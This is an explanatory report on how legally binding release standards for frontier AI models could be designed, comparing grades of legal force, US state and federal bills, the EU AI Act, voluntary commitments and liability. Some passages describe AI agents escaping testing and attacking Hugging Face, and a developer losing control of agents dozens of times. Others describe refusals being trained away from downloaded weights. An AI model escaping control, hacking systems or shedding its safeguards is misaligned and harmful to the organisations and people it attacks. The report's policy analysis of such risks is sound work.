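# Legally binding release standards for AI models: how mandatory rules could be designed and enforced

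## Release standards and the ways law can bind them

A release standard is a condition that an artificial intelligence (AI) model or its developer must meet before people outside the company can use the model. The debate about such standards concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. These models can write software, answer research-level science questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the best-known ones. For most of the history of these models, developers alone have decided when one was safe enough to release. Since 2023, China, the European Union and several US states have adopted laws that affect that decision, and members of the US Congress have proposed going further.

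A developer can release a model in two ways. It can offer a hosted service, running the model on its own computers and letting customers use it through a website or programming interface. Or it can release open weights, publishing the model's parameters (the numbers that make it work) so that anyone can download, run and modify them. The developer can switch off a hosted model but cannot recall weights that others have already copied.

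### From training to release

Training sets the model's weights. In the first and most expensive stage, the model learns to predict text and other data, which takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Lawmakers often use the amount of computation in training to decide which models a law covers. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of state and federal proposals by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives the usual American threshold as more than 10²⁶ computational operations over the whole of training. In later stages, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools such as a web browser and refuse certain requests. By then the company's staff are often using the model, and they can do so for months before any outsider sees it.

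Capability tests measure what a model can do, and safety tests measure how it behaves, for instance whether it deceives its users or can be talked out of a refusal. Nearly every developer that tests for severe risks tests for those involving biological weapons. The developer may start with written questions about laboratory virology, then have specialists probe the model in conversation. A more expensive test is the uplift trial, in which two groups of people without specialist training work on the same planning task, one with the model and the other with only ordinary internet access. Experts grade the plans, and the difference between the two groups' scores is the uplift, the help that the model adds. Careful testers use a version of the model that does not refuse, because refusals could lower the score and hide a dangerous ability.

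If the tests reveal such an ability, the developer can train the model to refuse, block dangerous questions and answers with a separate scanning program, watch accounts for suspicious patterns, and guard the weights against theft. Most of these safeguards work only for a hosted model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train the refusals away and run the model without the scanning program.

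Someone then has to decide whether to release the model. The larger developers have each written a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that lists severe risks, describes how the company will test for them and sets out the safeguards needed at each level of danger. Besides approving or withholding a release, a developer can add protections or restrict access. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because its tests could not rule out that the model would give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. In April 2026 it gave only restricted access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human guidance.

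The last step is to publish a report, usually called a "system card" or "model card", that describes the tests, results and safeguards. It tends to appear on the day of release.

### Conditions on the model and conditions on the developer

A release standard can apply to the model or to the people who make it. A standard for the model could require that, in the uplift trial, novices who use the model score no more than a quarter higher than novices who have only a search engine. The company could not release a model that exceeds this limit until better safeguards bring the score down. A test result is enough to determine whether a model meets this kind of standard.

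A condition on the developer might instead require that a team with no part in building the model review all test results before release, and that a named executive sign the decision. The evidence of compliance is then the company's records. A company can follow this procedure fully and still release something dangerous, because the reviewers can be wrong and the executive can overrule them. The pass mark can also fail, because a test detects only the dangers that somebody thought to measure, and only as well as it measures them.

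Legislation in American states has so far dealt almost entirely with developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies covering the period to June 2026, compares nine documents: six state bills, the European Union's code of practice for AI models, a set of company pledges made in Seoul in 2024, and a legislative proposal from Anthropic. All nine include four duties for developers: to write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess the risks of their models and take steps to reduce them. None of these duties sets a score that a model must reach.

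### Five grades of legal force

The same release standard can appear in a company blog post or in a licensing statute. For example, "before release, test whether the model can help someone make biological weapons" could have any of five levels of legal force, described below from weakest to strongest.

The weakest kind of release standard is a voluntary promise. Suppose a company announces that it will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. If it later skips the test or runs a weak one, no official can order it to do better. Its reputation suffers, and it may face penalties in court if a regulator can show that the announcement misled customers. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul, which by CSIS's count 20 leading companies signed, are voluntary. So are the agreements under which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let the Center for AI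 Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the US Commerce Department, evaluate models before release. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other organisations objected that voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

The next option is a duty to disclose, which requires the company to publish what it did, including whether it tested the model for the ability to help with biological weapons, by what method and with what result. A company that ran no such test could lawfully say so, though the admission would be embarrassing. It would break the law only if it said nothing or lied. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, takes this approach to outside evaluators. According to CSIS, legislators added a duty to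 hire one in July 2025 but removed it before the final text, so developers only have to disclose whether they used one.

Disclosure can also come too late for outsiders to object before a model is released. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a federal draft of June 2026, closely modelled on the state laws, that would require a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new model. The report covers intended uses, restrictions, risk assessments and any third-party involvement. A developer that publishes it at the moment of release complies in full.

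A law can go further by requiring a company to write and publish a safety framework and then follow it. If the framework promises an uplift trial for every new frontier model, releasing a model without the trial breaks the law, and the state can seek a penalty. This improves on a voluntary promise, which may have the same wording but doesn't carry that legal consequence.

But the company chose the test and can change it. Under the federal draft, whose framework rules closely track those of the states, a developer must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days. A developer that found its own biological test inconvenient could therefore switch to an easier one and tell the public up to a month later. Penalties for breaking a precise promise also give a company's lawyers a reason to prefer a vague one. SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both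 belong at this grade, and both also impose disclosure duties. Illinois SB 315 also requires outside audits, which make it more likely that a skipped test will come to light, but it belongs here too because the company still designs the test.

Under a duty to meet a government standard, the government rather than the company decides what is good enough. An agency might specify the uplift trial, the number of participants, the largest acceptable gap between the groups and the safeguards a developer must add if the gap is larger. The company runs the trial, judges for itself that the model has passed and releases it without prior approval. If the regulator later finds that the model failed, or that the company did not run the trial properly, it can fine the company or restrict the model.

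Government standards vary a good deal in precision. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, its term for severe, large-scale harm. The Act sets no pass mark for any risk, including biological weapons. The code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, gives more detail. The SAFE AI Act, a US proposal, would have the government set safety standards that models must meet. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. These powers put the bill at the upper edge of this grade.

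The FRONTIER Act, a rival US bill, is harder to classify. The July 2026 version, described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), required large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and told a Commerce Department official to set minimum requirements for the contents of frameworks. Such requirements are weaker than a standard for the model, because the official could make every framework include a biological weapons test and still let each company set the pass mark. Hashim and colleagues judge that the bill, as since revised, has no binding federal safety standards, so it fits best with the laws that hold companies to their own rules.

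The strongest grade is approval before release. The company sends its biological test results to a regulator and cannot release the model until the regulator approves it. A government standard may prescribe the same test, but under that standard the company may go ahead even if the regulator is short of staff or cannot decide, whereas under approval regulation it must wait. The two systems differ in much the same way when a test is inconclusive, because approval regulation normally puts the burden of proof on the developer, so doubt about the model counts against release.

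The MONITOR Act, the third US bill, would create a system of this kind. China already has one for generative AI services offered to the public, though it focuses mainly on the services' output, especially about politics, and less on weapons. The Chinese rules formally require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities, but in practice a provider waits for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to accept its registration before launching, which amounts to approval.

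### Legal duty and practical pressure

In 2026, the White House considered an order at the top of this scale but issued one at the bottom. After the restricted release of Mythos, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which future models with security implications would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". He was describing an approval requirement. According to CSIS, the order issued in June set up only a voluntary framework in which participating companies give the government access to models before release.

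Companies still faced government restrictions under the voluntary framework. On 12 June the government used export control law to bar people who are not US citizens from Mythos and from Fable, another Anthropic model. By August five Democratic senators were demanding an explanation. The Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) describes the oversight as unpredictable and the standards for judging whether a model endangers national security as opaque. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A company can thus face something close to an approval requirement with no statute behind it, no published test to pass and no settled procedure for contesting a refusal. The five grades do not capture this because they measure only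 legal duty.

### The main laws and bills in December 2026

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but California is still working out how to implement it. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) expect the state's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in the spring. Early in the summer, the Future of Privacy Forum listed it as awaiting the governor's signature, and by July Trahan's office was grouping it with the California and New York statutes.

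None of the three federal proposals is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and it was referred to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's legislative tracking page *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since put forward the revised version without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. She and two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, published an outline on 19 November and were still seeking advice on the wording, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before formally introducing a bill, followed on 2 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Senator Adam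 Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day in a release carried by the same service.

Any of these bills that the present Congress has not passed by the time its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

| Law or bill | Jurisdiction | Grade of legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Union | Government standard | In force; duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
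| SB 53 | California | Own published rules | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York | Own published rules | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Own published rules | Passed by the legislature; awaiting signature in early summer 2026 |
| Registration rules for generative AI | China | Approval before release, in practice | In force since August 2023 |
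| FRONTIER Act | United States | Own published rules | July version sent to House committees; revised version since put forward |
| MONITOR Act | United States | Approval before release | Announced in the Senate on 3 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | United States | Government standard | Discussion draft of 2 December 2026 |

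## The case for binding rules and the case against

The argument for making release standards mandatory has four premises:

1. A released model can cause severe harm to people who never agreed to the risk.
2. Competition makes voluntary standards give way.
3. A regulator can write and apply a standard that reduces the harm.
4. The reduction is worth the delay, the cost and the loss of competition.

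The case for a mandate depends on all four premises. If released models endangered only the people who chose to use them, consumer law might be enough protection, and if companies reliably kept their safety promises, a statute would add little besides paperwork. Later sections cover the third premise, that a regulator can write and apply a useful standard, because it depends on how well the tests work, who runs them and how the state catches violations. Evidence already exists on the other three.

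### Harm to outsiders

Releasing an AI model can harm people who, unlike its customers, never accepted its terms of service and can't avoid the risk by not using it. Examples include a person who catches a virus engineered with the model's help and a hospital whose computers a criminal uses the model to disable. Economists call such harm an externality. Because the developer collects the revenue while others bear most of the danger, a developer that considers only its own finances will take more risk than the public would choose.

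The clearest evidence of danger to outsiders comes from hacking. In July 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. The state also lists other targets, including foreign government databases that hold health information.

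OpenAI was still testing those models, and the state alleges that the company had deliberately left off the safeguards it puts on released ones. A release standard would not have stopped the attack unless it also covered testing. Still, the attack leaves little doubt that such models can break into a real organisation. A customer could deliberately ask a released model to do the same, and someone with downloaded weights could first train the model not to refuse.

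The public evidence on biological weapons is thinner and comes mainly from developers' own tests. Anthropic, for instance, added extra protections to Claude Opus 4 because it was uncertain about the danger. A sceptic can fairly object that a good written plan is a long way from a working pathogen. Supporters of a mandate reply that a credible chance is enough, because so many people could die and none of them would have had a say. Anthropic warned investors in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). But companies list even remote risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is little evidence of how likely the danger is. For now, the first premise is well supported for cyberattacks but rests more on caution for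 biological weapons.

### The record of voluntary promises

A binding rule removes the competitive penalty for delaying a release to run safety tests, at least among the companies it covers. Suppose there is no such rule, and two companies finish similar models in the same month, when each ought to spend another eight weeks on safety tests. If both wait, neither falls behind, but if only one waits, the other signs up the customers. Each therefore has a reason to release early whatever it expects the other to do, even if both would prefer that everyone waited.

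The record on the second premise is more mixed than the theory. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, on issues including outside testing, the security of model weights and public reporting. Fifteen companies signed that year, and Apple signed in 2024. They said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

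In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

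A score of zero means only that the researchers found no public proof, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose its defences. Some signatories also build few models of their own, so a promise to protect model weights hardly applies to them. But the White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, which Wang and colleagues consider the central flaw in the commitments' design. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much signing changed their behaviour.

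The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024 promised to set thresholds of intolerable risk in advance, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep it below those thresholds (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a safety framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the other eight as having published no framework, including the French company Mistral AI and three Chinese developers. The remaining two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents of a different kind.

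Some companies caught up after public criticism. In February 2025, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the original sixteen companies had fallen short of their promises, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. By the end of the year, Meta and xAI were on METR's list of companies with a published policy.

A published framework can still commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria modelled on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the paper acknowledges may be natural in so young a field. But it also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do, or to judge afterwards whether it had kept its word. SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on companies' own frameworks,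 so the same vagueness weakens both laws.

Anthropic's retreat best fits the theory. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards, regardless of what rivals did. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped those unilateral commitments. It argued, much as supporters of a mandate do, that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

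Competition does not lead companies to break all their promises. The six highest scorers in the study of the 2023 commitments were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which compete about as hard as any companies in the field. Apple, which was much further behind in AI, scored lowest. Anthropic also held back Mythos, though a general release would presumably have earned it more. The record better fits a narrower claim, that companies tend to keep promises that require little of them or win them credit. They are more likely to abandon promises that could delay them by months while a rival moves ahead, such as a promise to hold back a model until it is safe.

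### The White House Accord

The best voluntary alternative to a statute so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, watch for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent its models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes the problems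 they find.

The accord had no dates at first, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

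The accord is a real advance on the 2023 commitments. It covers training, so it addresses the kind of accident that hit Hugging Face, which a rule about release alone would miss. It also calls for an outside auditor, which SB 53 does not. The companies set dated deadlines about nine weeks after signing, and they can revise their controls as testing improves without waiting for a legislature.

But each company writes its own minimum standards, and no official can penalise one that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They report to the board, and none of the four layers includes a public report. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, are not among the six companies. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

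The signatories and their allies disagree about what comes next. The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", according to Basu. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the groups that joined its letter had asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits under government standards. They cited the summer's accidents and several whistleblowers, and complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

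A voluntary scheme can also be hard for outsiders to judge. In August the administration discussed a framework for evaluating new models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, then declined to publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. If the accord's auditors report only in private, the public will have no better evidence in 2027 of whether the companies kept their word than it had for the 2023 commitments.

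### Delay, cost and competition

Even if voluntary promises are weak, a mandate could cost more than it saves. Suppose a standard delays each major release by a month, at a cost to the public of $2 billion in lost benefits. If the standard guards against a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage, its expected savings exceed that cost once it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points per release. Supporters and opponents could both accept this calculation and still disagree, because nobody has measured either the benefit lost or the risk removed. Researchers have measured the losses from delaying medicines, which the section on drug approval covers.

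Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two American advocates of light regulation, think the losses would be enormous. In a passage quoted by the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of technology companies, they call licensing and similar proposals a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". They fear that the United States would lose the lead it built in the digital economy over the past quarter-century. Such losses are harder to notice than the harm done by a product on the market. A regulator who approves a dangerous model faces an inquiry, but few people will know about the research that a delayed model would have sped up.

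Thierer and Chilson argued against requiring approval for new AI applications in general, and the best reply is to regulate much less. A law limited to a handful of frontier models would not cover a hospital's scheduling software or a bank's fraud detector. This reply only partly succeeds, because many applications run on frontier models, and delaying a model delays them too. But their makers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, so they lose a few weeks or months of improvement.

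Some opponents of heavy regulation would accept a federal law if it replaced state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that such a law could help both consumers and industry, because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. Americans for Responsible Innovation instead wants a federal minimum that states are free to exceed. The choice affects the cost of a mandate, because a developer that must satisfy several regulators may have to run several sets of tests on the same model.

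Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to the whole strategy of controlling models. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue for resilience, meaning that society should prepare to withstand misuse instead of relying on keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud, so they would put most of the defences elsewhere, such as in email filters and better-protected computer networks. They also argue that restrictions concentrate AI in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if one of them fails.

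Resilience is worth having under any law, but it takes time to build, and a release standard can provide some of that time. If a new model can find thousands of software flaws, delaying its general release by two months gives the owners of that software a chance to repair it. Biological defenses can take longer, since a country may need years to build up vaccine production or improve ventilation. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument about how long any restriction lasts. If another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model six months later, the standard has given defenders only those six months to prepare.

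Neel Guha and ten co-authors, mostly at Stanford, raise a more practical objection in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They argue that lawmakers often choose disclosure, registration, licensing or auditing without checking whether it suits the problem, or whether anyone has the technical means and staff to make it work. Licensing, for instance, is a poor remedy for discrimination in hiring when much of the harm depends on how an employer uses the model. The AI Now Institute also worries about an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, because companies might treat compliance as a formality, capture the regulator and draw attention away from existing laws.

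This is a strong objection to a general licence for AI, but a weaker one to a standard for one or two severe dangers that arise from what the model itself can do, such as help with making a pathogen. Even for a standard that narrow, the regulator needs a test that measures the danger and people who can run it, so much of what Guha and his co-authors say bears on whether a regulator can write a working standard at all.

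The last objection is that licences protect incumbents. A $5 million compliance bill is trivial for a company worth a trillion dollars but could bankrupt a start-up, so established companies may welcome regulation that keeps newcomers out. Opponents have long pointed to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who in 2023 asked senators to create an agency that would license the most capable AI systems, set tests for dangerous abilities and require independent audits. By May 2025 he had changed his position and told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. His reversal suggests that OpenAI did not expect a licence to protect it, though the company may instead have decided that the delay would hurt it more than the protection would help.

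The usual answer to concerns about the cost to start-ups is to exempt small developers. A high enough threshold on computing power would spare nearly all start-ups, and a developer that can pay to train a frontier model can probably also pay for a few million dollars of testing. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and others who support licensing, adds that governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

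An exemption for small companies does little to help open-weight developers. A standard that requires developers to monitor for misuse or withdraw a dangerous model favours hosted services, because an open-weight developer can do neither and might fail the standard whatever its size. This is the most serious form of the objection that binding rules favour incumbents. Supporters of such a standard have to reply that open weights are more dangerous, and that reply works only for models whose weights would be dangerous to publish.

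Voluntary schemes can favour incumbents too. Under the August framework, a company reportedly submits its model for a review of up to 30 days. According to a second report by Fortune (2026), companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit theirs, and some argued that leaving them out would push customers towards "government-approved" closed models. A statute that states how to comply could be fairer to them than an informal arrangement between the White House and the largest companies.

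The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for a narrow standard that covers a few developers and a few catastrophic risks, and hard to defend for a licence that every AI product would need.

### Liability and insurance

The best alternative that opponents of a mandate can offer is to let developers decide when to release a model and make them pay for the harm that follows.

Suppose a release carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage, an expected harm of $10 million. A $4 million safeguard that halved the chance would save $5 million in expected damages, so a developer that knows it will have to pay for all the damage buys the safeguard. No official needs to write a test or set a pass mark. The developer knows its model better than any regulator does, and it has a reason to look for the cheapest effective protection and to think about dangers that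 no legislature has listed. The threat of damages also applies during internal testing, which a pure release standard does not cover.

The strength of the incentive depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm its model causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a judge or jury must decide what reasonable care would have been. A public release standard would help them decide, which is one reason to treat liability and regulation as complements as well as alternatives.

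Insurance would add a private inspector, because an insurer that may have to pay for an accident has a reason to examine the model, charge more for weak safeguards and refuse to cover a reckless developer. But insurers normally set prices from past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes. One flaw in a widely used model could also produce thousands of claims at once, so an insurer will want to limit how much it covers. A government could require insurance before release, but that requirement would itself be a release standard, with insurers doing much of the regulator's work.

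The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 that the threat of damages can be too weak because an injurer may be unable to pay for all the harm it does or may escape being sued. If the developer in the example has only $1 billion, the damages it can expect to pay fall from $10 million to $1 million. The safeguard would then save it only $500,000, so the developer would not spend $4 million on it. A much richer developer would also skip the safeguard if victims could prove what caused their losses in only one case out of five, because the safeguard would then save it only $1 million.

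The largest AI developers could pay for most accidents, which weakens the case for regulating the smaller risks. According to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly raising funds in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's prospectus set out a path to more than $2 trillion. But they could not pay for the damage from a pandemic. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, and the value of a company that had caused anything similar would collapse before it paid the first claim. A start-up that publishes open weights may have very little to lose even before an accident.

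Proving causation is even harder. Investigators who caught a bioterrorist might find textbooks, search histories and conversations with three chatbots, and would have to work out what each had contributed. If the attacker ran a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer would have no record of the conversation. A court would also have to decide whether the attacker's deliberate crime relieved the developer of responsibility.

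Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way to address the problem of limited assets. When a smaller accident shows that a developer was also risking a catastrophe, a court could add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen. The developer would then pay for the largest risks in advance, while it still has the money. This depends on smaller accidents happening first, and on judges estimating the damage from disasters that have never occurred.

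### California's suit against OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face was one such smaller accident. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, which covers harm to the community at large. He is seeking an injunction, civil penalties and other remedies. The suit could clarify how far existing law controls unsafe development, but it cannot settle how much a developer owes its victims, because it is not a claim for damages by Hugging Face.

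One issue is whether a company's safety assurances can be held against it. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies while telling the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant monitoring. If the court finds those statements misleading, voluntary promises would carry more legal weight in California than the companies making them perhaps intended.

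Another question is whether dangerous testing counts as a public nuisance. If it does, a judge could order OpenAI to adopt particular controls, which would give other developers a strong hint about what to do. But such a standard would formally bind only OpenAI and would come after the harm.

The suit already shows how hard it can be to obtain evidence. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling state investigators. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. A private victim without the state's investigative powers would probably learn less. A law requiring developers to report such incidents would help future plaintiffs as well as regulators.

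The penalties could be small or large, depending on how the court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 per proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). If the court counted each of the roughly 700 agents in the July attack as one violation, OpenAI would owe $1.75 million, too little to deter a company with its valuation. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, under the same law and a companion statute on false advertising, after the trial judge counted individual pieces of misleading marketing as violations.

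The case will not test the two main weaknesses of liability, because nobody seriously disputes whose agents attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI can afford to pay for the damage. A suit Florida filed in June comes closer to testing causation, since it concerns ChatGPT, a product already on the market. According to PPC Land (2026), the suit includes claims of negligence and strict liability, names Altman personally, and seeks damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's office is also conducting a criminal investigation, which it opened after prosecutors read conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. To hold OpenAI responsible for deaths like those, a court would have to decide what the chatbot added to a crime a person chose to commit, and it would face the same question after almost any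 deliberate misuse of a released model.

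## What counts as a release and which developers are covered

A law that sets a release standard has to specify which event triggers the duty to meet it and which developers have that duty. American laws and bills mostly apply the duty when outsiders get access to a model and select developers by the computing power they used in training, but both choices leave gaps in coverage.

### When outsiders get access

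Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other ...", unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The wording follows *California SB 53* (2025) almost exactly.

Without the exception for evaluation, a company would have to meet the standard before it could hire outside specialists to check whether its model did. But "primary purpose" is vague. A company could give a new model to 20,000 paying subscribers and call it a beta test. Collecting bug reports would be evaluation, but charging subscription fees seems commercial. Limiting the number of testers, or banning companies from charging them, would settle the question more cheaply than a lawsuit.

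Most duties under the EU AI Act depend on "placing on the market", which means first supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Under the Act's recitals, a model that a company uses only internally can still count as on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights. An unreleased model that answers a company's customer complaints would probably qualify. It probably would not under the American wording, because customers receive the model's answers but the model is not available for them to use.

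Ordinary hosted access is a release under both definitions. A limited release to vetted partners, such as Anthropic's release of Mythos, most likely counts too if the partners use the model on their own systems instead of just assessing it. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer that deploys a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons postpone its public report, provided it sends the report to the Commerce Department by the time of the deployment. That seems right for a model that finds software flaws, since officials learn of the danger before attackers do. A law with a stricter standard might also set an easier test for a release to fifty vetted partners than for a release to fifty million users.

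Publishing a model's weights is also a release, and under the FRONTIER Act it can count as a new one even if customers have used the hosted version for months. Adding a feature can also count as a new release under the bill. A model that could only write text becomes more dangerous when its developer lets it browse the web and run programs, even though its weights haven't changed.

It is harder to tell whether the rules cover a company that fine-tunes someone else's model, which means training the finished model further on a much smaller set of examples. Suppose a start-up downloads a very large open-weight model and spends a few days training it to draft contracts. Under the FRONTIER Act, the computing power of the original training run counts together with any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Read literally, this may make the start-up the developer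 of a frontier model and require it to publish a federal report. It would be more sensible to count only the start-up's own computing power, but nothing in the text specifies this.

Drafters have handled modified models in different ways. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a model statute (Ball, 2025), treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the new version, but imposes safety duties only on companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines make the modifier responsible, as a rule of thumb, when the modification takes more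 than a third of the computing power used in the original training.

These rules exempt the start-up, but they also miss the fine-tuning that matters most for safety, because training away a model's refusals takes very little computation. If the original developer trained the model on 20 trillion tokens (word fragments) and someone removes the refusals with 10 million, the second person has used one two-millionth of the computing power. No workable threshold would be low enough to cover that. The law therefore has to address this at the original release, by requiring the developer to assess how the model would behave without its refusals.

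### Updates to a model already on the market

Developers now keep updating their models and may retrain them every few weeks, so a law that applied only to new models would soon apply to very little. The usual solution is to require a new report or test after a "substantial modification".

The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial change as a significant change in how a model "is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The definition is nearly circular, because whether a change is substantial is supposed to determine whether it needs an assessment. It also describes changes in deployment, such as new features, and doesn't directly address retraining. A developer could replace the weights with ones much better at hacking, keep the same website and features, and argue that the deployment hadn't changed. A regulator would answer that this was a new model. The bill gives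 the Commerce Department 180 days to write clearer criteria.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish its transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The statute does not define a substantial modification. It leaves large developers to decide what counts as one and requires them to describe in their own frameworks how they do so.

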